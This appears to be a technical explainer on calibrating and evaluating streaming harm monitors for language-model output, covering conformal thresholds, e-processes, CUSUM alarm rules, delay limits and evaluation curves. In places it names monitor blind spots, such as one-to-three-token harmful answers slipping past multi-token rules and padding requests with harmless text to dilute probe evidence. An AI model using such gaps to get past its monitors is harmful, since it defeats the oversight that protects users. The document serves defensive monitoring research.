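With these minimum sample sizes, the threshold has to be the highest score in the calibration set, which may be too high to detect much harm. More examples allow a lower threshold. With 100 harmless cases, Gao could use the second-highest score for the 5% limit. With 372 harmless requests in the refusal task, the 12th-highest score was low enough.

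If there are too few examples, Gao's procedure sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never fires. This happened in a test with web-browsing agents, which had only 23 independent harmless units, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but it raised no false alarms only because the infinite threshold kept it from firing.

### Two ways to control the rate over a whole response

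Conformal methods use the ranks of past scores to bound errors on new data. They take the highest score from each harmless calibration response and choose a threshold from these maxima. Token scores within a response don't need to be independent, because the methods use only their maximum, but new responses must resemble the calibration responses, including in length.

Schirmer and colleagues tested two versions. The first is conformal risk control, which picks the threshold that flags the most text while still satisfying

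(false alarms among the n harmless calibration responses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit. With 100 responses and a limit of 5%, the threshold may produce up to four false alarms in calibration. The second version requires the limit to hold with high confidence and is therefore stricter. Schirmer and colleagues use a general statistical bound for it. Under Gao's rule, which has the same aim, only one false alarm in 100 would be acceptable at 95% confidence.

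The first version keeps the rate below 5% on average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator usually has only one. If the threshold leaves four of 100 calibration responses above it, the true rate has about a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. That risk may be acceptable for a chat service that can adjust the threshold later. An operator that has promised customers a limit would be better off with the second version.

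The other approach is an e-process, which keeps a running total of the evidence that a response is harmful. In its simplest form, the total after t tokens is

M_t = (probability of the scores so far if the response is harmful) / (probability of the same scores if it is harmless).

It starts at 1, rises when the scores look more typical of harmful responses, and falls when they look more typical of harmless ones. The monitor fires when M_t reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality guarantees that

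probability that M_t ever reaches 1/α on a harmless response ≤ α.

For a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor fires when M_t reaches 20. On harmless text, M_t behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game and quits on reaching 20. Because the game is fair, the gambler's expected final amount can't exceed 1, but it would if the gambler reached 20 more than one time in 20. The 5% limit holds however long the game lasts, so an e-process needs no separate threshold for long responses.

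For example, suppose each token's score is either high or low. High scores occur on 10% of harmless tokens and 40% of harmful ones, independently of the other tokens. A high score multiplies M by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Three high scores at the start of a response raise M from 1 to 4, 16 and then 64, so it passes the alarm threshold of 20 at the third token. But after 20 low scores M has fallen to 0.0003, and it then takes nine high scores in a row to trigger the alarm. The harmless opening delays the alarm because this example assumes that a harmful response is harmful from its first token. M would fall less during those 20 tokens if the calculation allowed for harmless openings.

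### What the comparison of methods found

Schirmer and colleagues compared the two conformal thresholds with two versions of the e-valuator, an existing monitor that uses an e-process. The true probabilities in M_t are unknown, so the e-valuator estimates them with a separate classifier for each step. The "anytime" version fires when the estimated M_t reaches 1/α, the threshold from Ville's inequality. The PAC version sets its threshold from the highest values of the estimated M_t on held-out harmless sequences, much as a conformal method does.

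All the methods took the same scores as input. In the first two tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B attempted mathematics problems, and a verifier scored each step. A solution counted as "harmless" in these tests if its final answer was correct. The third test used FineHarm, with token scores from a monitor by Li, Sheng and colleagues. In the fourth, the guard model Llama Guard scored each turn of conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

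The false-alarm rates stayed within their limits except on Mistral's solutions, where the anytime version exceeded both its 5% and its 10% limit. Ville's inequality applies to the true ratio of probabilities, so errors in the estimated ratio probably explain the excess. The PAC version stayed within its limits on the same solutions because it checks the estimated values against real harmless sequences.

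Which approach detected more harm depended on the dataset. On FineHarm, the conformal thresholds caught the largest share of harmful responses, close to all of them. On the red-teaming conversations, the PAC e-valuator did best, though every method caught less than 80%. Calibration can keep false alarms within a set limit, but it doesn't help a weak monitor catch more harm. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap between the two datasets mainly to the monitors' scores, since the FineHarm monitor had been trained on data from the same source as its test set, while Llama Guard, which scored the red-teaming conversations, had not.

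The conformal thresholds consistently fired earlier than the e-valuators. In the mathematics tests, they fired about halfway through incorrect solutions, while the e-valuators caught more of these solutions but much later. A threshold can react to a single score, whereas an e-process usually needs several. However, delay here is the share of the sequence read before the alarm and excludes misses, so the e-valuators may seem slower because the additional solutions they caught took longer to detect. This explanation is weaker for FineHarm, where the conformal thresholds caught more and fired earlier.

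Schirmer and colleagues also show that an operator can use conformal calibration to limit misses instead of false alarms, by calibrating on harmful sequences and accepting whatever false-alarm rate results. In their mathematics tests, setting a low limit on misses led to a high false-alarm rate. A single threshold can't guarantee low rates of both errors if the scores of harmful and harmless text overlap.

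### Monitors that never fire

A monitor can have enough calibration data and still never fire. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that warn when an agent is likely to fail its task. It counts each successful run in which the monitor fires as a false alarm, and sets the threshold with a conformal rule that aims for a false alarm rate of at most 10%. The main monitor is a neural network, but the paper also tests simpler monitors called finite-state automata. These assign each step of a run to one of a limited number of states, each with a fixed risk score.

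In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained 48 automata directly on the steps of agent runs. At the 10% budget, 25 of them raised no alert on any test run, including all 12 on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. They attribute this to tied scores. On WebArena, at most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs may score above the threshold. In automata they had built with another method, 15 to 62 of these runs reached the highest-risk state. A threshold low enough to raise an alert in that state would exceed the budget, and any higher threshold would raise no alerts at all.

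Yet these WebArena automata ranked risks well, keeping at least 90% of the main monitor's score on a ranking measure that ignores the threshold. They simply had too few distinct scores. On another benchmark, Huang and colleagues raised the limit on states from about a dozen to 167, and the number of silent automata fell from 13 of 24 to 1. A streaming guard that returns only "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" has a similar limitation, because its operator can choose between just two alarm levels. If both flag too many harmless responses, the operator must change the alarm rule or switch the guard off to meet the budget.

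The main monitor did not have this problem, because nearly every successful run had a different highest score. However, it exceeded its budget on some benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, its average false-alarm rate was between 10.8% and 13.1%, depending on how far ahead it predicted. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so these results do not contradict it. With 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Most of the excesses are within or slightly beyond that range, and 13.1% is about two standard deviations above the budget.

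A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero and meets any false-alarm budget, so testers should always report both the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful cases caught.

### Rates on real traffic

Few developers publish false-alarm rates from real use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Their system scores each exchange, meaning a user's message and the response so far. If the figure is a share of exchanges, the upper limit np implies that at most 0.5% of ten-exchange conversations and 2.5% of fifty-exchange conversations contain a refusal. Some of the refusals were probably correct, so the false-alarm rate should be lower.

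The system's first-stage probe, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic, can have a much looser false-alarm limit because a false alarm there uses extra computation but does not interrupt the user. A false-alarm limit for such a system should therefore specify which stage it covers.

Test sets of difficult harmless text give much higher rates. StreamGuard has a false alarm rate of 4.5% on harmless responses that resemble harmful ones. At that rate, a conversation of ten such responses would have a 37% chance of being interrupted if false alarms were independent. But most conversations contain few responses like these. If they made up 1% of traffic and the monitor flagged no other harmless responses, its overall false alarm rate would be 0.045% per response. Difficult test sets are useful for comparing monitors and for estimating how often they interrupt users with sensitive but legitimate questions,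 but they can't predict how often a typical user will be interrupted.

Public chat collections are closer to ordinary use but still differ from an operator's own traffic. Mishra and colleagues estimated false alarms on conversations that users had shared publicly, which they acknowledge are a substitute for customer logs. People may be less likely to share conversations about health, legal trouble or other sensitive subjects, where false alarms are probably more common.

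An operator can measure its own false alarm rate by running the monitor silently, so that it records alarms but doesn't stop anything. The operator can then count alarms per response and per conversation on the same traffic. When a live monitor cuts off a response, the user may leave or rephrase the question, and nobody can see whether later responses would also have triggered it. Someone still has to read the conversations flagged by the silent monitor to separate false alarms from correct ones, but at a rate like 0.05% that is only about 50 exchanges in every 100,000.

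## Alarm rules and the shortest delay they can reach

The point at which a monitor stops a response depends on both its scores and the alarm rule, so two operators who run the same monitor with different rules can see different delays and different numbers of false alarms.

### One score sequence, six rules

Suppose a monitor gives the first 12 tokens of a response the scores below, and harm begins at token 7. The high score at token 3 is a mistake, perhaps caused by the word "poison" in a harmless sentence.

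| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The bottom row belongs to a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. At each token it adds the score minus 0.5 to a running total, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Six rules give six different alarms on these scores:

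| Alarm rule | Alarm at | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 0.75 | token 3 | −3 (before the harm) |
| One score of at least 0.975, or two in a row of at least 0.70 | token 8 | 2 |
| Cumulative sum of at least 0.6 | token 9 | 3 |
| Three scores of at least 0.75 in total | token 10 | 4 |
| Two scores in a row of at least 0.75 | token 11 | 5 |
| Average of the last six scores at least 0.75 | token 12 | 6 |

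The order in which the rules fire depends on their settings. If the cumulative sum rule had a threshold of 1.5, it would also fire at token 12. A comparison of rules is fair only if they are all set to the same false-alarm rate.

Changing the threshold can't fix the single-crossing rule, because the mistaken score is as high as any of the harmful ones. With any threshold up to 0.9, the rule fires at token 3 or earlier, and with a higher one it never fires. The rule can still work well if the score changes slowly. In one response that *ADTGuard* presents, a list of suggestions for ridiculing someone in euphemisms, the risk score climbs as the suggestions accumulate and first exceeds 0.5 at token 105 of 236. That token is only formatting, and the score rose because of the four suggestions before it, which the user had already received.

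Requiring two high scores in a row keeps isolated spikes from triggering the alarm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this debouncing. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. This rule delays the alarm by at least one token, and by more if the scores on harmful text hover around the threshold, as they do at tokens 8 to 11.

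Debouncing helps less when false alarms cluster. Suppose 1% of harmless tokens score above the threshold. If these high scores occur independently, requiring two in a row cuts the share of harmless 500-token responses interrupted from about 99% to about 5%. But if each high score has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the same rule cuts the share only from about 92% to 71%. Real monitors are probably closer to the clustered case.

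Li, Sheng and colleagues' streaming content monitor instead stops a response at the k-th token it judges harmful, whether or not the k tokens are adjacent. Setting k = 1 gives the single-crossing rule. As they raised k towards 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Given the mix of harmful and harmless responses in FineHarm, this means the monitor went from stopping roughly 15% of harmless responses to stopping 1.5%. They suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer support, where interruptions annoy users more.

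A total count never goes down, so mistaken flags add up over a long response. In the example, the mistake at token 3 still counts at token 10. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 200 at random, a rule with k = 5 stops about 0.4% of harmless 200-token responses but 56% of harmless 1,000-token ones. A value of k that suits short answers may therefore be far too low for long ones.

CUSUM avoids this because its total falls on harmless text, so by token 5 the mistake no longer affects the total. CUSUM also uses the scores of 0.7 at tokens 7 and 9, which don't count under the rules with a threshold of 0.75.

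### Harmful answers of one to three tokens

The second rule in the table comes from *HaloGuard 2.0*. Its first part, a single score of at least 0.975, is meant to catch answers that comply immediately. Its second part, two scores in a row of at least 0.70, is meant to catch responses that drift into harm with moderate scores. The developers required every candidate rule to be able to fire on a harmful response of one to three tokens, such as a dose, a name, or "yes" in reply to a dangerous question.

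A rule that needs a long run of high scores can't fire on an answer shorter than the run. An average over a long window has a similar problem, since one or two high scores hardly move it. The developers point out that such rules do well on benchmarks because most harmful responses there are long, and that aggregate F1 hides the fault. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful responses, ten of them no longer than three tokens. A monitor that catches 900, including those ten, and raises 100 false alarms has an F1 of 0.900. If a new rule makes it miss all ten short answers, F1 falls only to 0.894. A tester could easily mistake this drop for noise, or accept it in return for slightly fewer false alarms.

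The developers' own multilingual guard fires only when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675, so it can't flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens, which they list as a limitation. It still has an F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages, five points above the best competing guard tested on the same labels.

They chose the two thresholds of the English rule by trying many combinations on the same six benchmarks they report. To check how much this inflated the result, they chose the thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, which lowered F1 only from 83.6 to 83.3. It matters more to an operator that they optimized for F1 rather than for a set limit on false alarms. At these settings the guard wrongly flags 14.3% of the harmless responses, many of which are deliberately difficult. A stricter limit would require higher thresholds, but the single-token threshold is already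 0.975 and has little room to rise.

Alarm rules also can't remove errors that persist from token to token. The first version of the guard mostly judged the prompt, and on responses that turned harmful partway through, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm. In a later version, 37.4% of false alarms on the benchmarks came within the first three tokens of the response. When the prompt makes the score high from the start, waiting for a second or third high score only delays the false alarm by a token or two. The developers had to retrain the guard on pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt.

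The retraining also showed that a guard with a higher F1 can miss more of the harm that starts partway through a response. The released guard averages the original and retrained models' weights, which improves F1. In an earlier development round, using the retrained model alone raised recall on the set with harm partway through from 47.6% to 72.6%, but lowered F1 on the benchmarks from 81.0 to 76.3. The developers suggest that an operator who cares most about stopping harm early might prefer a guard closer to the retrained model.

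### Evidence from several windows

In long exchanges about weapons, by contrast, a monitor that reacts to a few tokens will raise many false alarms, because a biologist may use dozens of alarming words in a legitimate conversation. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to the way developers train probes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* trains its probe by averaging the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, then weighting the windows so that the highest-scoring ones dominate the loss. This is close to taking the maximum over windows, so a single passage full of technical terms can decide how the probe learns to treat a 3,000-token exchange.

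He and colleagues replaced the weighting with the plain average of the eight highest-scoring windows. All eight have to score low for a harmless exchange, while several have to score high for a harmful one. They also penalized uneven scores among the suspicious windows, but only in harmless exchanges. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges tended to worsen detection, because a harmful request and its later elaboration can be far apart.

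With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the new method improved recall by 35.55%. The wording could mean percentage points or a proportional increase. A recall of 50%, for example, would rise to about 86% under the first reading and about 68% under the second. AUROC in the same comparison rose by only about 0.8 points, from an already high 97.4%, so a tester looking at AUROC alone would have seen a minor improvement.

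The gain was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, which average about 300 tokens. He and colleagues also report that long professional discussions full of technical terms still cause false alarms, and that an attacker might dilute the evidence by padding a request with harmless text.

Their measures do not include delay, which smoothing tends to increase. During generation, the probe averages the last 16 raw scores and then applies a moving average that gives each new value a weight of 0.1. If the raw score jumped to a new level at the harm onset and stayed there, the smoothed score would take 16 tokens to make half of that change and 31 to make 90% of it. That delay may be acceptable in an exchange of 3,000 tokens, but it is long for a short answer. The window also covers the user's request, though, so a plainly harmful question can raise the score before the answer begins.

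### Quickest change detection

Each of these rules waits for more evidence to avoid false alarms. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how long a detector has to wait, in a field called quickest change detection. In its standard problem, observations arrive one at a time and follow one distribution, p₀, up to an unknown point and another, p₁, after it. The detector should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it. For a streaming monitor, the observations are the token scores, and p₀ and p₁ are their distributions on harmless and harmful text.

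The field measures false alarms by γ, the mean number of tokens between them on text that stays harmless. Its best-known detector is the CUSUM rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954. In its original form the rule adds up logarithms of probability ratios:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t))), starting from S₀ = 0.

Here x_t is the observation at token t, and the alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold h. An observation raises the total if it is more common in harmful text than in harmless text, and lowers it if it is less common. The 12-token example used the score minus 0.5 as a crude substitute for this logarithm.

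Apart from the reset at zero, this is the logarithm of the e-process from the previous section. In the example there, a high score multiplied the evidence by 4 and a low score multiplied it by 2/3, so the e-process needed nine high scores in a row after 20 low ones. After 200 low scores it would need 61, because the high scores must offset all the earlier evidence that the response is harmless. CUSUM never falls below zero, so the length of the harmless opening does not affect how many high scores it needs.

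Because it resets, CUSUM loses the e-process's guarantee for a whole response and will eventually raise a false alarm if harmless text continues for long enough. Setting h = log γ, with the natural logarithm, ensures at least γ tokens between false alarms on average. This again follows from Ville's inequality, because harmless text has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever looking γ times more typical of harmful text from any given starting point, and CUSUM has one new starting point per token. For γ = 100,000 the threshold is 11.5, which takes nine high scores in a row to reach in this example (4⁸ = 65,536 is below 100,000 and 4⁹ = 262,144 is above it).

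### The least possible delay

Real harmful text does not produce only high scores, so the delay depends on how much evidence each harmful token adds on average. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = the average of log(p₁(x) / p₀(x)) over harmful tokens,

measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. (In this section D stands for information, not for the detection delay.) In the example, the 40% of harmful tokens with high scores add log 4 and the other 60% add log(2/3), so D = 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.31 nats per token.

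If the total has to climb to log γ and gains D per token, the climb takes about

log(γ) / D

tokens, or 37 in the example. In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that no detector can do better than this to a first approximation when γ is large. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first theory of its kind and shows that CUSUM reaches the limit. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's definition of delay.

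The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that that definition is pessimistic, because it takes the delay for the least favourable change point and the least favourable text before it. Moshe Pollak proposed averaging over the earlier text instead, and the survey reports that the same first-order limit applies to his measure.

If each harmful token carries 0.5 nats and the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 tokens (γ = 100,000), the shortest delay is log(100,000) / 0.5, or about 23 tokens. Making γ ten times larger adds log(10) / 0.5, or about 4.6 tokens. The table also gives the share of harmless 5,000-token conversations that the monitor would stop, which is 1 − e^(−5,000/γ) if false alarms arrive at a constant rate.

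| Mean tokens between false alarms (γ) | Harmless 5,000-token conversations stopped | Least delay, D = 0.1 | Least delay, D = 0.5 | Least delay, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39% | 92 tokens | 18 tokens | 4.6 tokens |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 115 tokens | 23 tokens | 5.8 tokens |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 138 tokens | 28 tokens | 6.9 tokens |
| 10,000,000 | 0.05% | 161 tokens | 32 tokens | 8.1 tokens |

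Tightening the false-alarm limit to cut the share of conversations stopped from 4.9% to 0.05% adds only 40% to the delay, while halving the information per token doubles it. Better scores therefore shorten the delay more than better alarm rules do, at least once the rule is reasonable. But false alarms cluster on certain subjects, so an operator still has to measure the conversation false-alarm rate directly instead of inferring it from γ.

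The formula also shows why short harmful answers are so hard to catch. To fire on one token with γ = 100,000, a monitor has to get all 11.5 nats from that token. The token's score must therefore be one that occurs less than once per 100,000 tokens of harmless text. The single-token part of HaloGuard's rule can meet a strict budget only if scores above 0.975 are that rare.

### The hallucination-onset study

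*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to the related problem of detecting when a language model starts to make things up. It used RAGTruth, a collection of generated answers in which people marked the hallucinated passages. The test set had 2,700 answers averaging about 126 tokens each, and 943 of them contained at least one hallucination. The detectors used 33 features per token, including statistics of the text, the generator's own token probabilities and an estimate of whether one text supports another.

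Itkin estimated that these features carry about 3.5 nats per hallucinated token. With γ = 100, the least delay is log(100) / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. (Itkin counts an alarm on the first hallucinated token as a delay of zero, one less than the convention used so far.) The real detectors were far slower:

| Detector at γ = 100 | Mean delay when it catches the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with Gaussian distributions | about 41 tokens | not given |
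| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, single crossing | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The Gaussian version of CUSUM assumes that each feature follows a bell curve and is independent of the others. Real features do not, so the rule adds up the wrong quantities and takes 41 tokens to raise an alarm, longer than a simple linear classifier takes. In the learned version, a recurrent network reads the features in order and outputs the odds that the current token is hallucinated. CUSUM then takes the logarithm of these odds, subtracts a constant so that typical faithful tokens score below zero and typical hallucinated ones above it, and adds up the scores.

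Most of the improvement came from better scores. Replacing the linear classifier with the nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier saved another 4.5. Replacing that classifier with the recurrent network saved 1.9 more, though that difference could be due to chance. These results agree with the formula, in which the information per token has the largest effect.

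These delays exclude misses, and the fastest detector caught the fewest onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer, the delays were between 56 and 66 tokens. Alarms before the onset also counted as misses.

A γ of 100 also allows very frequent false alarms. At a constant rate, about 70% of clean 120-token answers would trigger one. If the onset came halfway through a 120-token answer, a detector that ignored the text and fired at random, on average once per 100 tokens, would have a 55% chance of staying silent until the onset and then a 45% chance of firing before the end. Its recall would be 25% and its mean delay about 27 tokens, close to the results for the linear classifier. This comparison is rough because real answers vary in length and real false alarms cluster, but it suggests that recall at this γ is weak evidence of a detector's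 skill, whereas the learned CUSUM's delay of 11.5 tokens is clearly better than chance. Limiting false alarms to 1% of clean 120-token answers would require a γ of about 12,000, which raises the estimated floor to 2.7 tokens and would presumably lower recall further.

The learned CUSUM's delay was about nine times the floor. Itkin attributes a factor of 4.5 to lost information, since the network's score carries only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats per token in the features. Rescaling the score can't recover any of this, because doubling every score also doubles the threshold needed for the same false-alarm rate, so the alarm comes at the same token. Reshaping the scores as well as rescaling them recovered only 12%. The remaining factor of two arises because the formula assumes independent scores and a very large γ, and neither assumption holds here.

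The floor is uncertain because Itkin calculated the 3.5 nats with the same Gaussian assumptions that made the 41-token detector so slow. A method without those assumptions gave 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens, so the order of magnitude seems right.

### Where text departs from the theory

The formula assumes that the detector knows both distributions. But nobody knows the distribution of a monitor's scores on all harmful text or on all harmless text, and both change with the subject. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls it "extremely oversimplified" to assume a single distribution before the change and another after it. The paper extends the limit to a class of possible distributions before the change. The information per token is then roughly the divergence of the distribution after the change from the closest member of that class.

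A monitor's shortest possible delay therefore depends on the harmless text that is hardest to distinguish from harmful output. Harmful instructions for making a poison might differ from ordinary chat by 2 nats per token, but from a toxicology lecture by only 0.1. At γ = 100,000, the shortest delay is 5.8 tokens in the first case and 115 in the second. An operator who must also keep false alarms rare in toxicology lectures can't rely on a minimum delay calculated from average traffic.

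The assumption of one abrupt change fails in several ways. Harm often builds up gradually. If the information per token rose steadily from zero to 0.5 nats over the first 40 tokens, the total would reach 11.5 nats after about 43 tokens instead of 23. Harm can also stop before the monitor has enough evidence. The hallucinated passages in RAGTruth average about 11 tokens, so even the learned CUSUM typically raises its alarm around the time the passage ends. At 0.5 nats per token, a passage of that length contains less than half the evidence needed for γ = 100,000, so a monitor would usually miss it.

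The theory also assumes that nothing before the change shows when it will come, but in text a harmful request can signal it, as can the "However" after a polite disclaimer. A forecaster such as StreamGuard can use such clues to fire before the onset, so its delay can be shorter than the calculated floor. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the floor applies to monitors that react to harm already in the text.

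Token scores are not independent either. If every score were repeated four times, four tokens would carry only as much information as one, and the 23-token floor would become 92. The overlap between real scores is less regular. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), an earlier review, describes limits for dependent observations, but these also hold only when false alarms are very rare. In Itkin's study, neighbouring scores from the network had a correlation of 0.94, and the formula for dependent data predicted a delay of about 126 tokens. The measured delay was 11.5. Itkin explains that the correlation lasts about 22 tokens, but the detector fires within about 11, before the correlation has had its full effect. For text, the formula for independent scores therefore gives too low a floor, and the formula for dependent scores can give one that is ten times too high.

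Dependence also undermines the false-alarm guarantee. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, used a CUSUM rule to detect when a small model's mathematical reasoning goes wrong. Their scores depend on recent text, so they treat the theoretical false-alarm limit as a guide and measure the actual rate. They first assumed an average score of 0.15 on healthy text, and the rule raised an alarm on about 93% of all solutions, right or wrong. Setting this value from the scores of correct solutions raised it to 0.41 and made the alarms much more selective, but the measured false-alarm rate stayed above the 5% target.

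## Earliness–accuracy curves and single-number scores

Because theoretical false-alarm limits are unreliable for text, a tester has to measure how much delay and leakage come with each false-alarm rate. An earliness–accuracy curve plots delay or leakage against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. Readers can use it to compare two monitors at the same false-alarm rate, even if their developers chose different default thresholds. Epidemiologists use similar plots, called activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curves, to compare systems for detecting disease outbreaks.

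### Drawing a curve

The tester first fixes everything except the threshold, including the alarm rule, the waiting buffer and the test conversations. A replay evaluation then records the monitor's score at every token. These scores don't depend on the threshold, so one replay is enough for the whole curve. For each threshold, the tester then takes these steps:

1. Apply the alarm rule to the harmless conversations and compute the share with at least one alarm.
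2. Apply the same rule to the harmful responses and record where each alarm comes, or that the monitor missed the response.
3. Compute recall, recall within a few fixed delays, and mean leakage, counting every harmful token of a missed response.
4. Plot each result against the false-alarm rate from step 1.

With 1,000 harmless conversations, the lowest nonzero false-alarm rate the curve can show is 0.1%. A logarithmic axis works best for these rates, because the range below 1% takes up only a hundredth of a linear axis. *Activity Monitoring* (Provost, 2001), a conference talk on detecting events such as fraud, recommends counting false alarms per unit of time. For text, a tester could count them per million tokens as well as per conversation, in case the test conversations are shorter than real ones.

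The table shows results for monitors A and B from the earlier example, with each of the four harmless responses counted as a separate conversation.

| Threshold | Harmless conversations stopped | Recall | Median delay of A / B when caught | Mean leakage of A | Mean leakage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0 of 4 | 25% | 4 / 40 | 136 | 145 |
| 0.85 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 5 / 50 | 92.5 | 115 |
| 0.75 | 0 of 4 | 75% | 6 / 60 | 49.5 | 90 |
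| 0.65 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 6 / 60 | 49.5 | 90 |
| 0.55 | 1 of 4 | 100% | 7 / 70 | 7 | 70 |
| 0.35 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 7 / 70 | 7 | 70 |

Only the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.55 are worth using, because the others either leak more at the same false-alarm rate or raise more false alarms without reducing the leak. A's best leakage is 49.5 tokens at a false-alarm rate of zero and 7 tokens from 25% onwards. B's falls from 90 tokens to 70. A's curve is below B's everywhere, so A is the better choice whatever false-alarm rate is acceptable.

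A straight line between two points on a leakage curve also shows the average results of randomly assigning conversations to the two thresholds. If an operator applied the 0.75 threshold to a random half of conversations and 0.55 to the rest, A would stop 12.5% of harmless conversations and leak 28.25 tokens on average, halfway between the two points. Medians don't average in this way, so a straight line on a plot of median delay doesn't show the results of mixing thresholds.

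### Why delay can rise while leakage cannot

Lowering the threshold adds harmful outputs that the monitor catches late, which raises the median delay, but it also triggers the alarm sooner when scores climb gradually. If the median delay rises as the threshold falls, the only reason may be that the monitor is catching more harmful outputs.

When misses are counted in full, lowering the threshold can't increase leakage. Under the single-crossing rule, the alarm comes at the first token whose score reaches the threshold. Any token that reached the old threshold also reaches a lower one, so an existing alarm stays where it is or moves earlier, and a missed response stays missed or gains an alarm. No response leaks more than before, so the average can't rise. For the same reason, lowering the threshold can't reduce the false-alarm rate, so the leakage curve never rises from left to right.

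The argument also applies to rules that require two high scores in a row or k high scores in total. If a measured leakage curve goes up, something other than the threshold must have changed. For example, the tester may have generated new responses for each threshold.

Alarms before the onset also lower the leak, so the tester should plot their share at each threshold too.

### When two curves cross

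Suppose a third monitor, C, reaches its highest score at the first harmful token of every harmful response, but those scores are only 0.90, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.60. On the harmless responses, C scores the same as A and B. At a threshold of 0.75, C catches one harmful response and leaks 135.25 tokens on average, compared with 90 for B. At 0.55, C catches all four and leaks 1 token, compared with 70 for B. With straight lines between the points, the curves for B and C cross at a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

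Which monitor is better depends on the operator's budget. With a budget of 1%, an operator should choose B, even though C reacts far sooner when it reacts at all. With a budget close to the crossing, an operator can choose on other grounds, such as memory or cost.

Averaging over the whole curve hides this. The lowest available leakage, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, is 75 tokens for B and about 35 for C. Three quarters of that range is above 25%, and no chat service would accept false-alarm rates that high. A tester who wants an average should take it only up to the highest false-alarm rate an operator might tolerate.

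Operators without a fixed budget can instead weigh leaked tokens against interrupted responses. If one response in 500 is harmful, switching from B at 0.75 to C at 0.55 prevents 178 harmful tokens from leaking per thousand responses but interrupts about 250 harmless responses. The switch is worthwhile only if preventing one leaked token justifies about 1.4 interruptions.

### Confidence intervals from whole conversations

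A curve from a small test set can change a lot with a different sample, and two curves may cross by chance. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test set. The tester draws harmful and harmless conversations separately, at random and with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some conversations appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recomputes the curve, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results at each false-alarm rate as the interval.

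All the responses in a conversation must stay together in these draws. Suppose a test has 300 harmless responses from 30 conversations, and a monitor stops 10% of them. If the responses were independent, the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points. If the monitor stops either all or none of the responses in each conversation, the test has only 30 independent observations and the standard error is about 5.5 points. Drawing single responses would give about 1.7 points in both cases. Pairs of answers to the same prompt should also stay together.

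To compare two monitors, the tester should use the same draws for both and compute the difference each time. There are 256 equally likely ways to draw four harmful responses, with replacement, from the four in the example. At a threshold of 0.75, the 95% intervals for mean leakage are 5 to 136.5 tokens for A and 50 to 150 for B. They overlap widely because each monitor's mean depends mostly on how often the missed response appears in the draw. But both monitors leak the same amount from that response, so it cancels in the difference. B leaks 40.5 tokens more than A on average, with an interval of 13.5 to 63. Four responses are too few for a trustworthy interval, but using the same draws for both monitors also helps with large test sets.

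If the monitor is already in use at a fixed threshold, every draw should use that threshold. If the question is which monitor leaks less at a 1% false-alarm rate, the tester should choose the threshold again in each draw, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in that choice. Two curves clearly cross only if the intervals for their difference are entirely above zero on one side of the crossing and entirely below zero on the other.

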